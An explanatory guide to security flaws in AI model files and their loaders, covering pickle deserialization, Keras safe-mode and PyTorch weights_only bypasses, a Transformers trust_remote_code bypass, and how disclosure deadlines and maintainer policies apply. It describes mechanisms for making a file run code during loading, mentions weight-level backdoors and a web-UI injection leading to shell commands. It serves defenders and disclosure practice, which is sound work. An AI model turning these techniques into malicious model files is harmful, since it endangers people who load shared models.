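# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI model files and deciding how much detail to publish

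## Model files, loaders and ordinary vulnerability disclosure

A model file stores a trained AI model so that other people can use it without repeating the training. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and often a description of the model's structure. Common file extensions are .pt, .keras, .gguf and .safetensors. To use the model, a program calls a loader, the library code that reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory. An attacker can build a file that runs the attacker's code or corrupts the computer's memory during loading, so the victim only has to download the model and load it.

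Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw to the people who can fix it and, later, to the public. Researchers and software makers have argued about its rules for decades and now follow a rough routine. That routine fits some findings about model files better than others, because a finding may be a bug in a program, a file format working as designed, or one malicious file among millions.

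People share most of those files on sites called model hubs. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between programs that read one common format. The owner of a hub page can make it a gated repository, so that users must accept conditions or receive approval before downloading its files. Hugging Face also runs model scanners, which inspect model files and label them safe or unsafe.

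### What happens when a loader reads a file

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) defines serialization as converting a program's objects into an abstract form that is easy to share. Deserialization turns the stored bytes back into objects in memory, and many attacks on model files happen at this step. Formats differ in how much they store. A safetensors file holds tensors, which are arrays of numbers, but not the model's structure. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, can save the structure and training state along with the weights.

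PyTorch does this with pickle, Python's general object format. A pickle file is closer to a small program than to a table of numbers. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how Python reads one:

1. The loader passes the file's bytes to Python's pickle module, which treats them as a sequence of instructions.
2. Some instructions put plain values, such as numbers and strings, on a stack (a working pile of objects).
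3. Others give the name of a Python function or class. The module imports it and puts it on the stack as well.
4. Further instructions call that function with arguments from the stack and put the result back.
5. When the instructions end, the object on top of the stack goes back to the program as the loaded model.

A legitimate file uses the third and fourth steps to rebuild the model's tensors. A malicious file uses them to call a different function, which runs before anyone uses the model to make a prediction. The file does not need to contain malicious code, because pickle stores functions by name. An attacker can supply a name and some arguments to call a function already installed on the victim's computer. All of this is public knowledge, and Python's *pickle* manual page warns that the module "is not secure" and that people should unpickle only data they trust. Kellas and colleagues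 trace public warnings back to 2011.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, call pickle a code-based format because it serializes a model's code objects directly. They contrast it with data-based formats, which describe a model declaratively. Safetensors is a very simple data-based format. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted variant, describes a safetensors file as a short prefix, a header in JSON (a text notation for lists and named values), and the raw tensor data. The loader reads the header, finds each tensor and copies the numbers into memory. It never looks up a function named in the file. GGUF, a 2023 format widely used for large language models, also keeps its metadata separate from its data.

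JSON and protobuf, a binary notation from Google, are harder to classify because a developer can use either to describe almost anything. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, saves its models as JSON with no executable code, because every such model has the same fixed structure and the library supplies the rest. Keras, a library for neural networks, also uses JSON, but to describe networks that may contain nearly any kind of layer. The ONNX format uses protobuf to list operations from a limited set, which makes code execution unlikely. TensorFlow's SavedModel format uses protobuf for a much less restricted graph of computations, and TensorFlow's developers describe loading an untrusted SavedModel as insecure.

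A .keras file is a ZIP archive whose core is a JSON description of the network. Deserializing untrusted JSON does not by itself let anyone run code, as Python's manual notes, but the Keras loader then takes a name from the description, finds the Python object with that name and calls it with arguments that also come from the file. If the loader accepts too many names, the description works as a program even though it is written in JSON. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras checked little more than whether the name led to a function, so a file could present a function from outside Keras as a layer of the network. They found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit, and every one allowed an attacker to run code during loading. In their explanation, risk grows with what a format can express. *An Empirical Study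 on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) similarly identifies the risky formats as those that mix data with executable logic.

Even a format with no such logic depends on the loader doing its arithmetic correctly. huntr's *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats*, a guide for people who look for flaws in AI software, gives an example from GGUF, where a header field contains the number of entries that follow. If the loader allocates memory based on that number without checking it, a false value can make it write outside the allocated space. Programmers have known about this kind of memory corruption for decades in software that reads images and documents.

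When a file stores only weights, the user still needs code that defines the model's structure. If that code comes from a stranger, the user again risks running malicious code. PyTorch Hub, for instance, fetches a repository from GitHub and runs the model-loading code it finds there.

### Four places where a fault can lie

When a model file causes harm, or could, the fault may lie in the format's design, the loader, a scanner or that particular file. The location of the fault determines who can address it.

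Pickle is a clear example of a design fault. The international standard on vulnerability disclosure (ISO, 2018) lists insecure format specifications among the causes of vulnerabilities. Python's developers cannot simply fix this one, because a pickle module that refused to call functions would also fail to restore much of what people save with it. Framework developers have more options. PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader allows only a short list of functions and rejects files that use others. Model publishers can also help by releasing models in safetensors, a format Hugging Face introduced in 2022.

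The Keras flaw was a bug in a loader, so the maintainers could fix it in the usual way. In version 3.9 they limited imports to a list of trusted modules. Digregorio and colleagues then got around the limit by reusing functions inside Keras, and the maintainers tightened the checks again. These fixes protect only people who install them, and the same researchers found that Keras versions from 2023 were still downloaded much more often than most newer releases.

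Scanners can fail independently of loaders. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own demonstration files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Two files that exploited Skops received the final label "Safe" because none of the hub's scanners covered that format. The Skops maintainers had already fixed their library, but only the hub and the scanner companies could change the label.

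Sometimes a model file is malicious even though every tool works as its makers intended. Kellas and colleagues recount that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or open a remote connection to the victim's machine. The hub can take such a file down, but PyTorch's developers would learn nothing new about pickle from a report. A file may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden model behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. A backdoor can sit entirely in the weights, so even a perfect loader will load it without raising an error.

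One incident can involve several of these faults. When a scanner labels a malicious pickle file "Safe", the hub needs to remove the file and the scanner's makers need to fix the scanner, but neither step removes the weakness in pickle that made the attack possible.

### How much pickle remains in use

The fault in pickle's design still matters because the format remains widely used. Kellas and colleagues measured Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By March 2025, their sample had grown to 16,661 repositories, of which 44.9% contained a pickle model. These pickle repositories accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. *PickleFuzzer* puts the figure at the start of the period at 500 million.

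The download count overstates how often people load pickle. About 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads came from repositories that offered the same model in both pickle and safetensors, and many of those users may never have loaded the pickle copy. The count for repositories that offered only pickle is firmer, at more than 400 million downloads a month. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

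A restricted loader would prevent much of this if it could open the files. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's restricted loader does not allow. The often-quoted 15% therefore describes popular pickle-only repositories, not the whole 44.9%. Many of the forbidden functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, which Python programmers use for numerical work. One of the blocked models, a harmless tool for picking out names in English text, had over a million downloads. Its library turns off the restricted loader so that its models will load, and Hugging Face's scanner marks the file as suspicious. The researchers had to read the model's operations and the library's source code to satisfy themselves that the model was benign, which few users will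 do.

Their own remedy, PickleBall, uses a library's source code to determine which functions its models should need, and blocks the rest. On a test set of 336 models, it stopped all 84 malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the 252 benign ones. This is much better than a single fixed list, but about one in five benign models still failed to load.

People still publish new models in pickle format. *DITTO* (2026), a study of scanning for pickle models, examined recently created popular repositories on Hugging Face and found 8,859 files with valid pickle scan results. Hugging Face rated 5,840 of them safe and 21 unsafe, and labelled the other 2,998, about a third, "caution", which leaves the user to decide. Because these are counts of files, they don't show whether pickle's share of repositories has risen or fallen since March 2025.

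### From private report to public advisory

Ordinary disclosure begins with a private report to whoever maintains the software. If the finder cannot reach them, or if the flaw affects many vendors' products, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work after discovery into reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

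A report normally comes with a proof of concept (PoC), a file or procedure that shows the flaw is real. For a loader bug, the PoC is usually a model file. A careful finder gives it an inert payload, which does something harmless, such as writing a marker file, in place of an attacker's code.

In triage, the first examination, the maintainers try to reproduce the result and decide whether it is a vulnerability. ISO defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions that violate an "implicit or explicit security policy", so the answer depends on what the software was supposed to prevent. Security teams often describe this in terms of a security boundary, a limit that the software's makers promise an attacker cannot cross. If the finding qualifies, someone scores its severity from 0 to 10 using CVSS, a standard formula. The maintainers then write and test a fix, often with the finder's help.

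The flaw also needs a CVE, a public identifier for a single vulnerability. Only an authorised organisation, called a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), can assign one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor that is itself a CNA the first chance to assign identifiers for flaws in its own products. CERT/CC assigns the identifier when no affected vendor is a CNA, when a vendor declines, or when several vendors are involved and it is unclear who should assign it.

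Publication is the last step. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre typically shares its draft note and the CVE identifier with the vendor and the finder one to two weeks before publication. On the agreed date, the parties publish advisories, which explain the problem and how to get the patch or reduce the risk. The CVE record then enters the US National Vulnerability Database, where other companies' security tools can find it.

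One of the Skops flaws followed this routine almost exactly. Digregorio and colleagues reported it through GitHub's private advisory system and worked with the maintainers on a fix, which came out in version 0.12.0. GitHub, as the CNA, gave it the identifier CVE-2025-54413, with a CVSS score of 8.7. Among model-file findings, the routine best suits loader bugs like this one, in a maintained library.

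The international standard for vulnerability disclosure is ISO/IEC 29147, whose second edition dates from October 2018. It covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should investigate and fix vulnerabilities between those steps. ISO/IEC 29147 sets no universal deadline and lists a disclosure timeline as an optional part of a vendor's policy. ISO confirmed the edition in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. The project for the new edition, which ISO registered in October 2025, widens the stated audience from vendors to anyone who practises vulnerability disclosure, which would include finders, coordinators and, presumably, model hubs.

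### How long to wait

People have argued for more than 25 years about when the private stage should end. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, even if there is no fix. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that vendors hurry only when the public is watching. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainers privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Supporters of this approach argue that publishing a flaw before there is a patch helps attackers who would not otherwise have known about it.

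CERT/CC (2000) tried to settle the matter by announcing that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had produced a patch. The policy satisfied neither side. Government Technology reported that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that the wait favoured attackers, who "don't need 45 days", though Paller also doubted that CERT/CC could have satisfied both sides. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day limit. It argues that large organisations would struggle to meet a shorter one, and that open-ended secrecy leads frustrated finders to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

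Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's published answers (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). After it set a 90-day limit, vendors fixed 95.5% of the flaws in time. Project Zero reported these figures itself, for targets it chose, and volunteers maintaining a small library might not fix flaws as quickly as a large company. Still, the deadline was worthwhile if it led to the other fixes, since only 95 of 2,131 flaws were disclosed unpatched.

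Project Zero also argued that publishing flaws that remain unfixed helps attackers little. Its reports typically describe one flaw in a chain, and an attacker must find the others and make the whole chain work reliably. This argument applies poorly to model files, because a flaw that lets a file call any function during loading may be enough on its own. Project Zero noted that opportunistic attackers prefer design flaws and logic bugs because these take little extra work, and the Keras and Skops flaws were mostly of that type.

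Disclosure deadlines began to shorten in November 2026. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish details a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of when the fix appeared. Previously, if a vendor met the 90-day limit, Project Zero waited another 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. On 16 November, Anthropic, an AI company that now reports large numbers of flaws found with its own models, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

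| Policy | Deadline in December 2026 | Change already announced | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, patch or no patch | None listed | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* | 90 days, patch or no patch | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | 7 days |

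All three allow exceptions in hard cases. CERT/CC will wait longer when a fix requires changing a standard, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timeline for such flaws. Project Zero has granted exceptions five times in twelve years.

The argument for shorter limits is that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is safe only if nobody else finds it in that time, and that because of AI this can no longer be assumed. Anthropic is seeing others independently find more of the flaws it reports, and Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets that used to yield a few a year. Attackers can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost at once, so Silvanovich thinks a quiet period after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic accepts this last point less fully, and will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch,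 down from 45.

Anthropic and Project Zero also differ over severity. Anthropic gives maintainers more time for less severe flaws. Silvanovich rejects this, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Both positions are reasonable, but Anthropic's is about how maintainers divide their time, while Project Zero's is about how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

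Vendors warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline would expose users while repair processes were still slow. They also warned that it could lead companies to fix minor flaws that had a deadline before serious ones that did not, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they could not keep. For these reasons, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) objects more broadly that the speed of AI cannot replace a process that depends on people and trust.

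All of these deadlines depend on a maintainer having something to fix. Under the practice Project Zero described in 2025, if a vendor declined to issue a patch, Project Zero made the report public with its own assessment and treated the issue as an ordinary bug. A maintainer might decline to patch a model-file vulnerability, since some maintainers hold that models are programs and that anyone who loads one has already agreed to run it.

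## Deciding whether the finding is a vulnerability

A finder who has made a model file run code has found something dangerous, but not necessarily a vulnerability. Under ISO's definition, that depends on what the loader's makers explicitly or implicitly led users to expect. For most software, this is quick to settle. Users don't expect a photograph to run commands, so an image viewer that lets one do so has a bug, even if its manual never mentions the subject. Users have no such shared expectation for model files. Some projects tell them that a particular way of loading is safe, while others tell them that loading a model means running a program.

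Three questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. What did the software's makers promise about files from strangers? The promise may be in the security policy, in the documentation of the loading function, or in the name and default value of a setting.
2. Did the file break that promise under default settings, or under the settings the makers recommend for untrusted files? A user who turns off a protection against the makers' advice gives up the promise with it.
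3. Does anyone other than the user have something to fix? Maintainers can patch a loader or correct misleading documentation, and a hub can take down a file.

A finding that passes all three tests is a vulnerability, and the finder should normally report it privately. If the loader's makers promised nothing, or plainly warned users, the loader has no vulnerability, but someone else may still be able to act on the finding. For example, a malicious pickle file should be reported to the hub that hosts it rather than to Python's developers.

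### Projects that treat models as programs

TensorFlow's developers take the strictest position. Their security policy describes models as programs and equates using a stranger's model with running a stranger's code, because a saved model contains a graph of operations powerful enough that users should assume the file can do anything the TensorFlow process can do. The developers recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. They accept a report as a vulnerability only if the problem arises in a use that the policy describes as safe.

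As a result, whether a memory bug counts as a vulnerability depends on how an attacker reaches it. The policy names some input formats, including PNG images and WAV audio, that users can safely accept from strangers. If a malicious PNG corrupts memory while an ordinary model is processing it, that is a vulnerability in TensorFlow, but the same corruption triggered by a malicious model is not, because an attacker who controls the model could already run code. However, the policy also states that compiling models through the recommended routes should be safe, so an attack on the compiler through a malicious model would seem to be in scope.

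TensorFlow's developers warn that the danger of an untrusted checkpoint (a file of saved weights and other variables) depends on the code that uses it. For example, if a user's program builds a file path from a stored value, an attacker who changes that value may be able to redirect the program to another file. The fault is then in the user's program, so TensorFlow's maintainers have nothing to patch.

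PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy that shipped with version 2.6, also describes models as programs, but it ranks the ways of loading them. It rates Safetensors as the safest. It calls the restricted loader, selected with `weights_only=True`, "also secure to our knowledge", although that loader has a much larger attack surface. It says users must never load an untrusted file with `weights_only=False`. The statement about the restricted loader amounts to a hedged promise, but it confusingly appears under a heading whose topics, according to the policy's opening lines, PyTorch does not consider vulnerabilities. A literal reading would exclude any report that the restricted loader had failed, but PyTorch has not applied the policy that way.

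These policies are reasonable for pickle and SavedModel. If a project accepted reports that such files can run code, it would imply that it meant to make them safe, so some users would take more risks.

The policies still leave users with a difficult job. TensorFlow's developers themselves write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models. Advising users to run models in a sandbox also doesn't make every bug inside the sandbox acceptable. Browser makers isolate web pages too, and they still fix bugs that let a page corrupt memory. The statement that "models are programs" describes formats that can call functions well, but it is a weaker reason to excuse a parser that mishandles a table of numbers.

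A similar view affects which reports earn money. The bounty platform huntr pays people who find flaws in open-source AI software. Under its *Participation Guidelines*, as they stood in September 2025, a report that a local library loads pickle files is likely to be marked "informational" unless the maintainers ask for validation. The guidelines make an exception for libraries with a built-in server that lets remote users upload pickle files and so run code on it. The cases differ because a person who loads a pickle file on a laptop chose that file, while a server's operator did not choose what a stranger uploaded.

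huntr's guidelines tend to favour maintainers, who are often volunteers. huntr generally respects a maintainer's wish not to issue a CVE, but reserves the right to overrule it when a flaw puts many users at significant risk. It also asks finders to consider whether attackers are likely to use the flaw and whether it affects a significant share of the project's users. These questions are sensible for deciding what deserves a bounty but less useful for deciding what is a vulnerability, because a project can also break a promise through a rarely used feature.

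One Keras case suggests that developers may fix a problem even after a report of it is rejected. Digregorio and colleagues found a February 2024 report to huntr that a little-used way of loading Keras weights allowed pickle. The report seems to have been rejected. In January 2025, Keras's developers changed the code to disallow pickle there, without an advisory or a CVE.

### How llama.cpp narrowed its scope

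llama.cpp runs language models on a user's own hardware and reads GGUF files, which contain no instructions to call functions. Even so, before 2026 its *Security Policy* treated untrusted models much as TensorFlow does. It told users to always run them in a sandbox, and it did not count any issue covered by its usage advice as a vulnerability. It told finders to report other vulnerabilities privately but did not list the parts of the project where a flaw would qualify.

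The llama.cpp maintainers treated a flaw triggered by a malicious GGUF file as a vulnerability, although a strict reading of their policy could have excluded all such flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an integer overflow in the GGUF parser, in which a calculation produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. A malicious file could trigger the error and cause reads or writes outside the allocated memory. The maintainers fixed the parser, and GitHub assigned the CVE.

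The policy changed on 11 January 2026. The developer ngxson (2026), in *security*, a proposed edit subtitled "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability", put forward the change, and a second developer approved and merged it. By March, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* accepted private reports only about listed parts of the project:

- the core library
- the ggml folder, which contains the GGUF parser
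- the Python package for GGUF files
- the server, but not its web interface, its experimental features, features unsuitable for untrusted environments, or bugs that only cause denial of service (making the server unavailable)

For most problems outside the list, the policy directs finders to open an ordinary issue, which anyone can read. Finders who follow these instructions therefore practise full disclosure, the reverse of the usual advice. The narrower scope saves volunteers from handling minor reports in private, but an out-of-scope flaw is not necessarily minor. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, described a malicious link that could make the web interface submit a message on the user's behalf. If the user had enabled tools and allowed them to run without confirmation, the message could lead to shell commands. Corona reported this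 as a public issue, following the project's security instructions. The flaw did not involve a model file, but a model-file flaw in one of the example programs, for instance, would also have been reported publicly under the March policy.

The narrower policy covers the folder that contains the GGUF parser but still excludes the usage advice, including the part about untrusted models. The earlier fix suggests how to reconcile the two. A GGUF file that corrupts memory during loading is in scope because the format should never allow that. A model that loads correctly and then produces harmful text is one of the risks the policy leaves to the user.

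A finder should reread the project's policy on the day they report. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, a vulnerability report that was on Hugging Face by late July 2026, quotes the project as saying it has disabled private reporting and wants patches submitted as public proposals. This is one reporter's quotation, but it contradicts the March policy, which told finders to use private advisories and allow at least 90 days for a fix.

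### When a file breaks a promise

PyTorch's restricted loader is the clearest test of the procedure, because whether the finding is a vulnerability depends almost entirely on what the makers promised. In April 2025, the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) published CVE-2025-32434, a flaw found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou. Zhou's report is mostly an argument about the documentation. PyTorch's security page treated loading with weights_only=True as safe, and people used that setting because they knew the alternative was not. Zhou showed that a file could run code even with that setting. Running code would have been normal behaviour for pickle with weights_only=False.

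The flaw affected versions before 2.6.0, where the restricted loader was not yet the default. A finder who considered only default settings would therefore have rejected one of the best-known vulnerabilities in model loading. The flaw put users at risk who had followed PyTorch's advice and turned the restricted loader on, so recommended settings need to count as well.

Nine months later, Zhou received credit for a second flaw in the same loader. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that in CVE-2026-24747, the loader failed to check some of a checkpoint file's instructions and the declared size of its stored data. A malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. By then the restricted loader was the default, so ordinary users could be affected without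 changing any settings.

The 2025 report demonstrated command execution, while the 2026 advisory describes memory corruption that might lead to it. This difference hardly matters for deciding whether the flaws are vulnerabilities, because PyTorch had told users that this way of loading was secure, not merely that it blocked unlisted functions. It was also clear who had to fix both flaws, since only PyTorch's maintainers could repair the loader.

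Hugging Face made a comparable promise about a setting in its Transformers library called trust_remote_code. When this is set to False, the default, the library is not supposed to run Python code that comes with a model. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how a malicious configuration file, written in plain JSON, could bypass this setting. Transformers copied fields from the file into its own settings, including settings meant only for internal use. One of these internal settings could name add-on code for faster computation, which the library would then download from Hugging Face and run without checking trust_remote_code.

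The flaw became public as CVE-2026-4372 on 24 May 2026, and the wider technology press covered it in June. The CVE record, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, describes it as a bypass of the trust_remote_code mechanism.

It is less clear whether this happened "under default settings". The trust setting was at its default, but the attack also needed an optional package. Underhill (2026) notes in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that the package is not enabled by default but is common on machines that run models on graphics processors. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable Transformers versions over roughly six months, compared with about 1.7 million downloads of the optional package. Download counts don't equal user counts, because automated systems may download a library many times, but the smaller number is a better guide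 to how many installations were exposed. Pluto Security says those installations were disproportionately production systems with valuable credentials.

This affects how serious the flaw was, but not whether it was a vulnerability. Someone who installs a package to make models run faster has not agreed to run code from strangers. The maintainers also had something to fix. In version 5.3.0 they stopped the configuration file from setting the internal fields, and made the library require trust_remote_code=True before it runs add-on code from outside an official collection. The second change applied the existing promise to a route that had bypassed it.

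Sometimes another program turns off a protection without the user's knowledge. Skops once had a setting that made it trust everything in a file. Users who chose this setting would have had little to complain about, but as Digregorio and colleagues recount, one of Skops's own command-line tools used it internally. This could expose people who had never chosen it, and the problem was assigned CVE-2024-37065. The same reasoning applies to libraries that turn off PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models will load. If a malicious file then runs code, PyTorch has worked as documented, and the finder should look at what the other library's maintainers told users.

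### The dispute over Keras's safe mode

The people responsible for Keras disagreed about whether there was a promise at all. Keras lets developers include their own Python functions in a network as "Lambda layers", and a saved model can contain the code of those functions. Versions before 2.13 ran this code during loading without any restriction, an older vulnerability known as CVE-2024-3660. Keras 2.13 introduced a setting called safe mode to block such code. Digregorio and colleagues attribute the flaw to the absence of this setting, which makes safe mode the remedy for a recognised vulnerability.

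Keras turns safe mode on by default. Its documentation warned that a file might run arbitrary code if the user turned the setting off, so a reader could reasonably infer that leaving it on would prevent this. According to the documentation, safe mode applied only to the newer .keras format.

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested that inference in a study accepted by the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They read the source code of Keras and Skops by hand, concentrating on the security features. At the time, neither the .keras format nor safe mode had a CVE. The Skops developers had promised "secure persistence". The library listed the unfamiliar types in a file, and the user had to approve them before loading it. The developers did caution in the documentation that the library was still under development and might have unresolved security problems. The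 researchers found six flaws, which broke these promises in different ways.

| Flaw | Library | How a file broke the promise | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras | Presented a function from outside Keras as a layer | Limited imports to trusted modules |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras | Used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | Tightened the checks and blocked some internal functions |
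| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras | Used the older HDF5 format, for which Keras ignored safe mode | Extended safe mode to the older format |
| CVE-2025-54413 | Skops | Reached functions that the user had not approved | Checked types properly and showed the user more of what a file would access |
| CVE-2025-54412 | Skops | Made the approved name differ from the function that ran | Made the name match the function |
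| CVE-2025-54886 | Skops | Caused a documentation tool to fall back on a pickle-based loader | Required the user's permission for pickle |

The second Keras flaw has another identifier, CVE-2025-8747, for a file-download step that Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog reported independently. A disclaimer that software is unfinished does not necessarily rule out a vulnerability report. The Skops documentation includes one, but the maintainers accepted all three reports and worked with the researchers on the fixes.

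The dispute concerned the HDF5 flaw. When a user loaded one of these older files with safe mode on, Keras never passed the setting to the code that read the file. An attacker could run code simply by putting it in a Lambda layer, and the user saw no warning. The danger behind CVE-2024-3660 therefore remained for these files, even for users who had upgraded to Keras 3.

The researchers first reported the finding to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports for projects connected with Google. The team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It said that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that its review panel had changed its mind while considering the previous Keras flaw. It conceded that "safe_mode" might be a poor name. It also said that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree, and suggested contacting them on GitHub.

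The Keras team disagreed with Google's security team, which had closed the report. According to *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) in the GitHub Advisory Database, the researchers got no reply from the email address in Keras's security policy, so they used GitHub's private advisory system. The Keras team acknowledged the problem and fixed it in version 3.11.3. Google, in its role as CNA, assigned it CVE-2025-9905.

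Google's security team made a serious argument when it wrote privately to the researchers that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", because models are code. An attacker needs only one combination of Python objects that the checks miss, as the bypass of Keras's first fix showed. If the team calls safe mode a security boundary, it commits to fixing an unknown number of such bypasses, and each fix may encourage users to trust a protection that will fail again.

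Digregorio and colleagues agree with much of this, including that people should treat shared models as code and that no file format can guarantee safety. Their disagreement is about what the makers owe to users who relied on a setting called "safe mode". The person who reported the problem to Keras acknowledged that the documentation limited the setting to the newer format and that the behaviour was in some sense intentional, but objected that Keras accepted the setting and then silently ignored it. The reporter had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none expected this, even after reading the documentation.

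The reporter of the HDF5 issue also asked for much less than a safe loader, proposing that Keras show an error when someone tried to use safe mode with an older file. That error would have been accurate even if safe mode had many other flaws. Google's argument explains why no one can promise to stop every malicious model, but it doesn't justify silently ignoring a security setting. The Keras team made the better decision on this report. The explicit promise did not cover HDF5, but the setting's name, its default value and the lack of a warning implied that safe mode did, and the maintainers had a practical fix.

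Google can still withdraw the promise for future reports, but to do so fairly, it needs to tell users in the documentation and preferably also in the name of the setting. Telling researchers privately does not change what everyone else has reason to expect.

### What users believe the setting does

An implicit promise depends on what people believe, so Digregorio and colleagues ran a survey. They recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals directly, without revealing that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, 9 in cybersecurity, and the rest in related fields.

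Each respondent rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be loading a shared model with each of four short scripts, and gave reasons for any discomfort. Two scripts used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, one with the restricted loader and one without.

| Setting | Mean comfort, off | Mean comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
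|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe_mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 (83%) | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch weights_only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

Of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on, four were security specialists and four were among the 44 respondents from other fields. The researchers suggest that the name "safe mode" may explain part of the difference between the two frameworks. Their other explanation is that PyTorch users have to supply the model's structure separately when weights_only is on, and may see this as an extra risk.

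Some increase in comfort is justified, because safe mode blocks a known attack. Most respondents also stopped listing code execution as a concern, which is harder to defend because safe mode was failing in several ways at the time. Most of these users apparently relied on the setting even though Google's team was telling researchers not to.

The sample is small and self-selected, and the researchers call the results indicative rather than representative of machine-learning practitioners. Statistical tests show that the differences are unlikely to be chance variation among these respondents, but not that other practitioners would answer the same way. Respondents also saw both versions of each script, so the changed setting may have drawn their attention and exaggerated the contrast. They reported how they would feel, which may differ from what they do at work. The survey is decent evidence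 that users see safe mode as a protection, but much weaker evidence of what they expect when the file is in the older HDF5 format. There is little evidence on that question beyond the reporter's conversation with colleagues.

### When the makers say no

A finder can work through the three questions carefully and still have the report refused. It then matters who refused it and why. Google's security team declined the HDF5 report but left the Keras developers to decide for themselves. A maintainer may also close a report because the flaw is outside the scope of private reporting, even if the flaw is real.

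A finder may also obtain a CVE despite a maintainer's refusal. Tokarev and Itach (2026, *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*) went to another CNA, the security company VulnCheck, after llama.cpp's maintainers closed several of their reports without fixes. A CVE obtained this way shows that a CNA accepted the claim, but it does not establish what the maintainers had promised.

The finder has to state in the report which security promise the finding breaks, and give the software version and the date of the documentation. Google's view of safe mode changed between two reports from the same researchers, and the llama.cpp project rewrote its policy, so a link alone may later lead to different wording. Zhou's report on PyTorch needed only a few sentences because it began with the security page users had relied on.

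## What a report must show

Besides naming the broken promise, a report must show that the failure happened on a version people use and that the file caused it. A finder who claims more than the test showed will quickly lose the maintainers' trust. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, warns reporters about errors such as inferring a security vulnerability from a crash without enough evidence.

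### From a crash to running code

The claims below run from weakest to strongest. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What this proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | A file that stops the loader every time, the error message, and a similar file that loads normally | A stranger's file can stop the program | Whether the loader misused memory or gave up on purpose |
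| Invalid memory access | A checking tool's record of the loader reading or writing outside its allocated memory, with the place in the source code | The loader has a memory bug that a file can trigger | Whether an attacker can do more than cause a crash |
| Controlled write | Two files that differ in one field, with a matching difference in what the loader writes or where | The file's author chooses what goes into memory that the file should never reach | Whether an attacker could turn this into running code on a normal system |
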